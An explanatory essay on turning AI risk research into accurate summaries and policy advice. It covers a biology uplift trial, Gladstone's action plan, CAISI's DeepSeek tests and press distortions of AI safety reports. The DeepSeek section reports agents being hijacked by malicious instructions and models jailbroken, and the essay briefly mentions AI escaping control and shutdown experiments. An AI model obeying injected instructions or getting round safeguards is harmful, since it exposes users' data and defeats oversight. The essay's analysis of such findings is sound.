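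OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, but one case doesn't show that capabilities a company "cannot rule out" usually turn out to be real. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons, and the best public evidence on this is still inconclusive.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

That evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

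The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to use. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference is one person, so it could easily be due to chance.

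Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

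After seeing the data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which makes this analysis post hoc. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Reading the interval

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI makes no difference. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI. At the central estimate, about 28 would succeed with it. At the bottom of the interval, only 15 would, so AI would have made them worse at the task, perhaps by giving wrong answers that they believed. At the top, 52 would succeed.

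The interval is a credible interval, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside it if the statistical model and its assumptions are right. The same model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale and "very likely" on the US intelligence scale.

That figure is a likelihood, and confidence in it should be fairly low because it comes from one trial in one laboratory, there were few successes on the harder tasks, and the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. "AI probably helps, but the evidence is weak" fairly describes both the likelihood and the confidence.

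Anyone copying numbers from the paper could confuse two intervals that happen to have the same upper end, 2.62. The comparison of four people with five, which is about completing the whole core sequence, gave a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The other interval is for a typical single task.

### Why "no help" and "40% better" both mislead

The trial was too small to show that AI gave novices no help, although someone who reads only the main result could report that. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion, and it would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

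The paper's abstract makes this mistake easier. It says that the models "did not substantially increase" completion and gives the interval for the typical task. But it omits the much wider interval for the main result and the trial's lack of statistical power, which the main text discusses at length. An official who read only the abstract would probably be too reassured.

"AI made novices 40% better" overstates the result. It presents the middle of a wide interval as a firm finding, and leaves out both the possibility that AI made no difference and the fact that the analysis was post hoc. It also suggests that novices with AI were more successful at the whole process, when slightly fewer of them completed it than novices without AI. A relative figure can also sound large when the underlying numbers are small. Even if the 40% applied to the core sequence, it would raise completion only from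 6.6% to about 9%.

People who worry about biological weapons and people who think the worry is exaggerated can both find support in this trial. The sceptics can point out that beginners usually failed, with or without AI, and that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI models had done very well on written biology tests, but those tests are evidently a poor guide to whether a beginner can do the work. Those who worry can point out that the models are now more than a year old and that the participants may not have used them well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine.

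Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But the trial left out hard parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks. The results could therefore understate what a skilled user could do with AI and overstate how close a beginner would get to a weapon.

### Three summaries of the trial

The first summary is for a minister who is responsible for AI or public health:

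> A 2025 trial did not settle whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work like that needed to make a virus. Four of 77 people with AI completed the main tasks, compared with five of 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. AI probably gives some help with single tasks (about an 85% chance), but that estimate is weak because it comes from one small trial. The trial does not cover AI models released since late August 2025, and you could ask officials whether anyone is testing newer ones in the same way. This trial alone is not a reason to relax or tighten the rules.

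The second is for a foundation that funds research on biological risks:

> The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology, published in February 2026, was too small to answer its main question. Four of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of 76 without it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting this. A later analysis of the same data estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial used models from mid-2025. A repeat with current models would need about 440 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling, unless it used tasks that more beginners can finish. We would fund a pilot first, because experts greatly overestimated how many people would succeed. An AI industry body helped to pay for the original trial, so independent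 funding would be useful.

The third is for an executive who decides whether a company's next AI model is ready for release:

> This trial does not show that we could safely remove our biological safeguards. Four of 77 beginners with AI completed the main laboratory tasks, compared with five of 76 without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. AI might multiply a beginner's success rate on a typical task by as much as 2.6. The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that were available in summer 2025, with safety classifiers switched off. It did not test our new model, our safeguards or skilled users. Before release, we should decide whether to run a laboratory trial of our own. If we cite this one in the system card, we should state how many people finished and that the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit.

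### Why the summaries differ

All three summaries include the counts, the small size of the trial and the age of the models, because leaving out any of these could change any reader's decision. The counts are easy to repeat in a debate or meeting, and they make it obvious that the main result depends on very few people.

The readers need different parts of the interval. The minister mainly wants to know whether AI helps at all, so that version gives the probability of any benefit and puts the warning about confidence in the next sentence. It leaves out the interval because the experiments suggest that many readers wouldn't use it properly. The drawback is that the minister doesn't learn how large the benefit might be. A minister about to decide on a specific safeguard should have the interval, with an explanation like the one about 20 novices out of 100.

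The funder gets the full interval because its width is the reason to pay for another trial. The figure of 440 comes from a standard formula for planning a trial that compares two success rates:

people in each group ≈ 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it. The factor of 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference, using the same significance test that Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial. Doubling the odds would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and with those rates the formula gives nearly six times as many people as the original groups had. Easier tasks would reduce the number, but we would learn less about who could make a virus. Of the three readers, only the funder has to weigh that choice.

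The upper end matters most to the executive, because a safety decision should allow for the plausible bad case. The danger could still be greater than the 2.6 suggests, so the next paragraph lists what the trial didn't test. The safety classifiers are especially important. The researchers had switched them off, so the trial gives some evidence about what the models could do, but none about whether a company's safeguards work.

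Only the funder's version mentions who paid for the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders gave advice on the design but had no authority over it. The result also isn't especially convenient for the industry, so the funding probably doesn't change what a minister should do. But a minister who plans to cite the trial in Parliament needs to know about the funding, because an opponent might well bring it up.

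## How findings become recommendations

A trial or test shows what happened. To recommend what to do about it, a writer has to add judgements that the research didn't produce. Summaries often omit these judgements, so readers can't tell where the evidence ends.

### Four steps from finding to advice

Suppose someone cites the 2025 laboratory trial to argue that AI companies should make their models refuse more questions about biology. The argument has four steps, and a reasonable person could object at any of them:

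| Step | In this example | A possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | AI probably helps beginners with single laboratory tasks | The trial was too small |
| How bad the outcome is | More people could make a dangerous virus | Beginners would still fail at the harder stages |
| What the policy would achieve | Stricter refusals would stop some of them | They would switch to a model that anyone can download |
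| Value choice | Safety matters more here than making AI useful to honest biologists | Slower medical research also costs lives |

Research can help with the two middle steps, but this usually takes different studies by different people. Biologists who run a laboratory trial have no special knowledge of how well refusals work. More research wouldn't settle the last step, because two people can agree on every fact and still weigh safety against medical progress differently.

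A summary can skip steps in an argument without stating anything false. For example, it might say, "AI probably gives beginners some help with laboratory work. Governments should require stricter refusals." The first sentence is a fair account of the trial, and the second is advice, so it can't be false in the same way. But placing them together suggests that the first is enough to justify the second. A summary also skips steps when it argues the opposite, that the trial found no significant benefit and new rules are therefore unnecessary.

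### Advocates and honest brokers

The best-known account of how experts can handle these steps is *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the US political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the reader's choice to one policy. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out the available options and what the evidence implies for each, and leaves the choice to the reader. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate names a restaurant, while the broker hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town.

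Pielke considers open advocacy a normal part of democracy, but he objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts push a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thinks honest brokers usually have to work in groups, since one person rarely knows all the options well enough to present them fairly.

### The UN panel and "do not wait"

The UN tried to separate the roles by giving them to different bodies. Its scientific panel on AI reports evidence without prescribing policy, and governments discuss what to do at a separate meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, introduced the panel's first report on 1 July 2026. In the text of his remarks, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026), he told governments "Do not wait" and drew "a single lesson", that governments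 and the public will lose influence over where AI leads if it keeps advancing without common rules.

Guterres's message assumes that acting early will do more good than harm, which the panel doesn't claim. According to an automatic UN transcript, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that policy fails when policymakers wait for evidence and also when they act without it. Guterres passed on only the warning about waiting. He also named no specific measure, so his advice is hard to dispute or follow.

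Guterres has a political job, and delivering this message was part of it. He called the message his own and left the co-chairs to present the findings, out of respect for the panel's independence. UN News' *'The science is here'* separated his message from the findings less clearly. It put "do not wait" under "Key takeaways", just below a list of the subjects the report covers, where a hurried official could easily mistake it for the panel's conclusion.

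Several reporters at the launch were unhappy that the report recommended nothing. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel hadn't called for an international body to examine new models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report because it doesn't prescribe policy. A reporter from AFP pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing their science to governments, and that it hadn't worked. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He said scientists could still give policy advice elsewhere, as he and Ressa both do.

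Even the co-chairs found this rule hard to keep. Ressa told reporters that governments should regulate the systems that spread manipulative content instead of policing individual posts, and she called this the "strongest directional claim" in the panel's report. A government that opposes such regulation would reasonably call it advice. Bengio's separation is still worth attempting, but it can't be complete, because values also affect which questions researchers study and how much evidence they require. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how sure they need to be before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Anthropic makes this kind of judgment when it treats a model as able to help amateurs build weapons because it can't be certain either way.

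### ControlAI's campaign statement

ControlAI, an open advocate, asks UK parliamentarians to support a four-sentence statement, which García Martínez reproduces in her account of the briefings. According to its first sentence, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That is an accurate report of who has given a warning, but the statement contains no evidence about the risk itself and no estimate of how likely it is.

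Relying on authority makes some sense here. Few MPs can assess research on AI, and it is informative when people who profit from a technology say it could be catastrophic. But experts who agree on the priority may disagree about the policy. The other sentences assert that specialised AI brings benefits, that superintelligent AI "would compromise" security, and that the UK can secure the benefits and mitigate the risks by introducing the binding regulation it has promised. The experts' credentials, including their Nobel Prizes, don't support the last claim. An MP could accept the warning and still doubt that British regulation would have much effect on companies that are mostly American or Chinese.

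When ControlAI showed a draft to some parliamentary staff and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, over 100 parliamentarians had done so. García Martínez concludes that campaigners should ask how many people gave a piece of feedback, and should require much more feedback to change a central message than a minor one. The same caution applies to softening a research finding because a few insiders disliked it.

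It doesn't show that the word helped, because ControlAI didn't test a version without it. The wording may also have made signing easier than the insiders expected. Supporters agree that others have warned of extinction, without predicting it themselves, and ask the government to do something it had already promised.

ControlAI has since moved from recommending regulation to recommending a ban on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, based on the same expert warning. García Martínez supplies the missing premise, that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". If that is true, a ban makes much more sense than regulation. But that claim is far more disputed than the fact that famous people are worried, so a summary of the case for a ban should spend most of its space on the claim.

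### Gladstone AI's action plan

In November 2022 the US State Department commissioned a report on AI risk from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, under a $250,000 contract. Gladstone published its plan in March 2024. The plan is no longer current, but its 13-page executive summary is a good example of turning a warning into a complete programme of government.

Harris, Harris and Beall begin *Defense in Depth* (2024) by claiming that advanced AI is creating "entirely new categories" of catastrophic risk, some of them comparable to weapons of mass destruction. They cite four sources for this: their own earlier survey, a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power, a social media post by a co-founder of Anthropic, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive. They also fear that someone could steal the most advanced models and use them against the United States, or that developers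 could lose control of their own systems. By page 3 they see a "clear and urgent need" for the US government to intervene.

They then recommend five groups of measures:

- interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain
- training and contingency plans for officials
- public money for safety research and standards
- a new regulatory agency that could license AI development, along with criminal and civil liability
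- international law, with an international agency to check that countries comply

They give the example of regulations strict enough that someone starting from scratch would need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4.

Harris and colleagues openly make the value choice to seek "a wide margin of safety" because the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible. They also admit that some of their recommendations may be flawed and that experts should check them. But readers don't learn until page 11 that the "timescale and degree of risk are highly uncertain". An uncertain danger can still justify urgent action, but readers need to see the danger and its uncertainty together to judge whether this one does. The argument is weakest on what the plan would achieve, because the summary doesn't estimate its cost or how far it would reduce the risk. Harris and colleagues call the measures proportionate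 on the basis that they consulted experts.

Those consultations are also the main evidence for the plan. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people over 13 months, including officials, computing and security experts, and contacts at the leading AI companies. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes these as interviews about which risks worry people most. If so, they would help identify what could go wrong but would be a poor guide to how likely it is, because people who aren't worried would have little to say in response.

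The executive summary also leaves out one of the plan's most controversial ideas. TIME reported that Gladstone wanted authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful open-weight models, with jail as a possible penalty. The summary mentions supply chain controls and criminal liability only in general terms. A legislator who supports open-source software might therefore back the plan after reading the summary but oppose it after reading the whole document. Readers can also praise the plan before reading it closely. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a LessWrong post from the day the plan came out, said it looked "pretty great", based on reading the executive summary and skimming the rest.

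TIME also noted that Gladstone runs AI briefings for government employees and that parts of the plan call for heavy spending on educating officials. The advice may still be right, but readers should know that Gladstone could benefit from it.

Press coverage concentrated on the most frightening possibility. The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*, which relayed a CNN report, put extinction in its headline. The text of the executive summary mentions extinction only in a footnote defining catastrophic risk. The article's subheading correctly says that the State Department commissioned the report, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the department agreed with it. Gladstone states on the title page that the views are its authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the US government. Some coverage was more balanced. TheStreet's *Expert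 on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) quotes the data scientist David Bader, who saw "a lot of hype" but also many real threats.

### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

Gladstone's evidence was mostly opinion, but even good test results can be presented with advice that they don't support. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and is part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The department's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, has a heading for each main finding. The table compares four of these headings with the test results. The percentages in the last row come from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

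| Claim in the announcement | Test result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek models cost more than comparable US models | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance |
| They are far easier to hijack | In a simulated workplace, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions |
| They are far easier to jailbreak | With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
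| They advance Chinese Communist Party narratives | One DeepSeek model repeated misleading narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, against 2–3% for US models |

The two security claims follow closely from the tests. The claim about cost generalises from a single American model. The announcement gives a ratio of four to one for party narratives, but that ratio doesn't show that most of the DeepSeek model's answers contained no such narratives.

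The biggest jump beyond the evidence is in a quotation from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, which appears above these findings. He says that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested models from one Chinese company, so its results can't show that a French or Canadian model is dangerous. Poor performance also isn't a danger in itself, since a buyer can choose a better model. Lutnick's conclusion depends on a view about how far the United States should rely on other countries. Many people share that view, but a benchmark can't test it.

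CAISI was much more careful in its own report. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes a disclaimer that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also called the results preliminary and acknowledged known limitations in its measurements. The announcement included none of these caveats. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had released a newer model that same week and that CAISI hadn't tested it.

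Representative Darin LaHood hoped that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek would win support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The tests support the act less directly than they seem to. CAISI ran the models on computers it controlled, as Ticong explains, so the tests couldn't show what DeepSeek's app does with a user's data. The app's handling of data is probably the main reason to keep it off an official's phone. The hijacking results better support a different rule, one against using DeepSeek models as agents with access to government email or passwords.

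### Criticism and defence of the evaluation

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He discloses that he develops AI models with fewer restrictions than usual. His strongest point is that using DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but downloading the model and running it on your own computer does not. He accuses NIST of blurring these two uses by counting downloads while warning about national security. He also objects that CAISI used private tests that outsiders can't repeat, and that it left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which might have had the same weaknesses.

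Some of this criticism goes too far. Hartford stresses that there is no evidence of hidden spying code in the models, but the announcement doesn't claim that there is. CAISI did include one open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and found it at least as hard to hijack as any DeepSeek model. Running a model locally also doesn't prevent hijacking, because an agent on a company's own server can still follow instructions in a malicious email. Private tests are useful too, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro the following spring, the model did better on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report than on CAISI's own set, which included private ones.

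The spring evaluation is also some evidence against the charge that CAISI only promotes American products. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest US model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of the 2025 result, and published this without a quotation from a minister. An agency that chose one of DeepSeek's rivals on cost in September would have needed to reconsider that choice by May.

Hartford's criticism is much stronger against Lutnick's quotation than against the tests. Hartford accepts that the models are easier to jailbreak and tells developers to add their own safeguards. Yet he dismisses the whole evaluation, largely because of the policy he sees behind it. Other readers who dislike that policy may do the same and never reach the part about hijacking, which would be useful to them whatever they think of American trade policy.

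### Should a summary give advice?

There is a good case for including recommendations in a summary. Legislators ask what they can do, and may put aside a summary that doesn't tell them. Researchers who have spent a year on a problem often know which measures are practical, and if they don't share their views, legislators are left with the advice of lobbyists, who don't hesitate to give it. Refusing to recommend anything can also be a way of avoiding responsibility. Ressa admitted at the UN launch that it might "sound like a cop-out".

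Recommendations give people a reason to reject the evidence. A senator who opposes new federal agencies may dismiss Gladstone's whole plan because it proposes one, including its warning about stolen models, even though that warning supports better security regardless of who oversees it. Recommendations can also outlast the evidence behind them. The price comparison with DeepSeek was out of date within months, but a law based on it could last for years.

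Whether a summary should include recommendations depends on who writes it and who will read it. A body such as the UN panel needs the trust of governments with opposing aims, so it has good reason to leave recommendations to others. A foundation's grant investigator writes for one reader, who has asked for a recommendation and shares most of the investigator's aims. Most summaries of AI risk research fall between these cases and can include advice as long as they clearly separate it from the findings.

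### Ways to keep evidence and advice apart

The simplest method is to label each kind of statement. Each section of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about another Chinese model, starts with a table that has separate rows for CAISI's overall assessment, its test results and the developer's claims. In one table, CAISI judges that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable model that anyone could download when it came out. Readers can check that judgement against the results in the next row and see where CAISI disagrees with the developer. The assessment has no row for policy, but a writer could easily add one.

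Another method is to list options with their costs, as Pielke's honest broker would. For an official deciding how departments may use DeepSeek, the 2025 tests could lead to a table like this:

| Option | What the tests contribute | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the app on government devices | Little, because they didn't examine the app | Small, since staff can use other apps |
| Allow DeepSeek models on government servers, but not as agents with access to email or passwords | Strong support from the hijacking results | Some lost automation, and someone has to enforce the rule |
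| Make every model, from any country, pass a hijacking test before it becomes an agent | Some support, because models differed so much | Staff time, and delays for American models too |
| Make no new rule | Evidence against this for agents, less for other uses | A department might deploy an agent that is easy to hijack |

The official can now see that these tests give little support to the ban LaHood wants on government devices, although there may be other good reasons for it. Listing options takes more room than making a single recommendation, and a writer can still rig the list by placing one sensible choice among several absurd ones. Showing a draft to someone who prefers a different option is a good way to catch this.

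When the reader wants a recommendation, it can go in a marked box that names who is giving the advice and includes all four steps:

> Our security team recommends that departments not give agents that run on DeepSeek models access to email or passwords. In US government tests in 2025, such agents were far easier to hijack than those using leading American models. A stolen password could expose personal records, and this rule would remove one way of stealing it. We think that protection is worth losing some cheap automation, though a department that holds no sensitive data might reasonably decide otherwise.

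The finding is inside the box because people will copy the box without the rest of the page. The last sentence is there so that readers with different priorities know they can use the evidence without taking the advice.

A longer list of recommendations should also show which ones are essential. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide early what they are willing to concede. In his example, someone who thinks either a carbon tax or a trading scheme would work has room to compromise. Harris and colleagues partly did this when they called their proposals "semi-flexible" and accepted that existing offices could do some of the work they had planned for new ones. They could also have named the one or two measures they would keep if Congress rejected the rest.

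## How press reports and machine summaries change the message

Many decision makers never read even a report's executive summary. They hear about the report from a press release, a news article, a think tank's note or a chatbot, each of which shortens the text again. Mistakes can enter at any stage, including in the report itself, and later readers usually can't tell where.

### How a figure of 77% changed its meaning

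In the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent in one competition "identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. According to the key information box on cyberattacks, this placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. The Extended Summary for Policymakers gives the same ranking. An official could reasonably conclude that one AI system found most of the flaws in some real software and beat nearly all the human experts it competed against.

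Neither conclusion is right. The full section identifies the competition as the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025. Seven teams reached the final, each with an automated system that combined language models with conventional security tools. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists together found 54 of the 70 flaws that DARPA had planted, or 77%. DARPA later corrected *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reducing the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the teams' combined score to 86%. The winning system found 43 flaws by itself, according to its developers' paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). That is 68% of the corrected total.

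The ranking almost certainly comes from a different event. No human teams competed against the systems in DARPA's final, but human and AI teams competed against each other in a hacking contest that Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the shutdown experiments, held with the company Hack The Box in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and that the best AI team solved 19 of 20 puzzles and came 20th, in the top 5%.

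Even in its proper context, the "top 5%" figure needs qualifying. Of the 403 teams, 245 solved nothing, and the best AI team was only in the top 13% of the rest. The organisers had also chosen puzzles that an AI agent could work on without connecting to other machines. In a larger competition the same month, the best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov give the 5% in their abstract but the 13% only in the main text, so the figure was already missing a qualification before anyone else repeated it.

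| Version | Who found the flaws | What they found | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's first count | Seven teams' systems together | 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) | Nobody |
| DARPA's corrected count | Seven teams' systems together | 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) | Nobody |
| Full section of the Safety Report | "One AI system" | 77% of the flaws that the organisers introduced | Nobody |
| Key information box | "An AI agent" | 77% of vulnerabilities in real software | Over 400 mostly human teams |
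| Executive summary | "An AI agent" | 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Nobody |

In this case, a trade news site kept a condition that the scientific assessment left out. Expert reviewers missed the omission over several rounds, probably because they judged whether the claim was plausible without opening the two sources cited for it. The claim was plausible because AI systems had become good at this kind of work.

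Without the word "planted", the 77% figure also describes something nobody could measure, because nobody knows how many flaws a large piece of real software contains. DARPA could calculate a percentage only because it had put the flaws there. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is arguably better evidence of what the systems can do in practice.

The number also doesn't show how much of the success was due to AI. In *SoK*, a study of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to find the same 63 flaws by fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program unusual inputs until it fails. Fuzzing found 34 of them without a language model. The comparison is a little unfair to the competitors, because the researchers aimed the fuzzing at parts of the software they knew were vulnerable. Still, an official who credited AI with everything the finalists found would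 probably overestimate its contribution.

The executive summary lists the result under "malicious use", although the competition was about defence. DARPA gave more points for repairing a flaw than for proving it existed, and the teams repaired 43 of the 54 flaws they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA also arranged for all seven teams to release their systems for free. Bengio and colleagues do say in the same paragraph that it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. But someone responsible for hospital computers would learn from the summary only that AI can find flaws, and might never ask whether one of these tools could fix the hospital's own.

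Going back to the original source doesn't always settle a number. DARPA states in the text of its announcement that the teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 out of 54 is 80%. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, as the correction at the bottom of the page makes clear. Counts would have avoided the problem, and an accurate sentence for the executive summary needs only counts:

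> In a 2025 US competition, seven AI-based systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and repaired 43 of them. No human teams competed against them.

### The 23% of biological AI tools

The International AI Safety Report says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have a high potential for misuse. These tools are specialised models for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a new protein. The figure appears to come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Their researchers rated 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest-risk group.

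The 23% figure is easier to summarize accurately than the 77%, as long as "highest-performing" stays with it. A think tank's note that shortened the finding to "23% of biological AI tools are dangerous" would apply it to a much larger group of mostly weaker tools. The rating is also a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse, not the result of an uplift trial, so it doesn't show that anyone with the tool would get closer to making a weapon. A short version that keeps both qualifications is "Experts rated 13 of 57 leading biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse."

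### One paper, several lead claims

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) warned governments that AI systems might soon do most AI research themselves. This could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. The paper got a lot of attention because its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

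The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a summary of the paper on its website. Chan and colleagues begin by stating that AI already plays a major role in building AI, then write that "preliminary evidence suggests" this "could" set off an explosion. They describe both large benefits and extreme risks. They ask policymakers to find out how far AI research has been automated, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects.

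News outlets emphasized different points. Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Axios, 2026) and Stan's *The window for action may close* (The Next Web, 2026) use the same quotation in their headlines, but it isn't in the online summary. The Brazilian magazine Exame led with the danger that the pace of AI progress could become uncontrollable in the coming years. The Greek technology site InfoCom led with the policy request for state "control" or "oversight" (the Greek word can mean either) in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

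Two headlines dropped or weakened the condition in a warning about the window for action. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, the authors wrote that the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins. The Next Web's headline omits that condition. Axios's headline replaces it with "if AI begins improving itself", a much weaker condition because AI already helps to improve AI. Someone who saw only the Axios headline could think the window was closing now.

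Exame's lead is harder to match to the summary. There, Chan and colleagues use "the next few years" for when some experts think AI research could become fully automated. An explosion might follow later or not at all. They warn about superintelligent systems escaping control, and they treat the pace of progress as something governments could still limit.

In their summary, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. HotNews.ro, which based its article on one in The Guardian, instead mentions Anthropic's claim that AI produces 80% of the company's source code. The 80% figure is less important here because Anthropic's engineers may still decide what to build and check the result. The summary also omits that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure,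 which Anthropic (September 2026) noted in a post on measuring the pace of AI development.

Translation added another mistake. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) also relays The Guardian's report, but one quotation has "information explosion" instead of "intelligence explosion". If a Russian official copied that sentence into a briefing, the minister would read a warning about rapid growth in data. The Romanian article has the right word, so the mistake probably arose in the Russian version, not in The Guardian.

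Some of the coverage was more informative than the summary. According to InfoCom, which cites Axios, the authors acknowledge that a shortage of computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns from research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. In the online summary, Chan and colleagues mention diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks only as obstacles that the feedback loop could overcome, and they don't mention hardware. A minister who read only the summary would miss the main reasons for doubt. InfoCom also explains that the authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, so readers shouldn't take the paper as company policy.

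HotNews.ro's headline, like MK.ru's, attributes the warning to the "godfathers of AI", a nickname for three researchers, but its article explains that the third, Yann LeCun, didn't take part. Readers who know that LeCun has long been sceptical of such warnings would see that the three don't agree.

InfoCom's angle, the request for oversight, was probably the most useful for decision-makers because it gives a legislator a proposal to examine. A headline about a closing window creates urgency without suggesting what to do. The request also shows that the paper is partly advocacy, which someone who saw only "AI pioneers warn" might not realise.

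### Where exaggeration begins

Researchers often blame journalists for exaggerated coverage. The best-known evidence on this comes from medicine, and it puts much of the blame on universities. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, took 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the study it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

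| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the study gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A claim of cause based on a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about people based on animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, as the last column shows, but they mostly repeated what the universities had sent them. AI research has close equivalents of all three kinds of exaggeration. The Commerce Secretary's warning about foreign AI was advice that went beyond the DeepSeek tests. Making a claim about ordinary use from a laboratory demonstration is much like making a claim about people from a study of mice.

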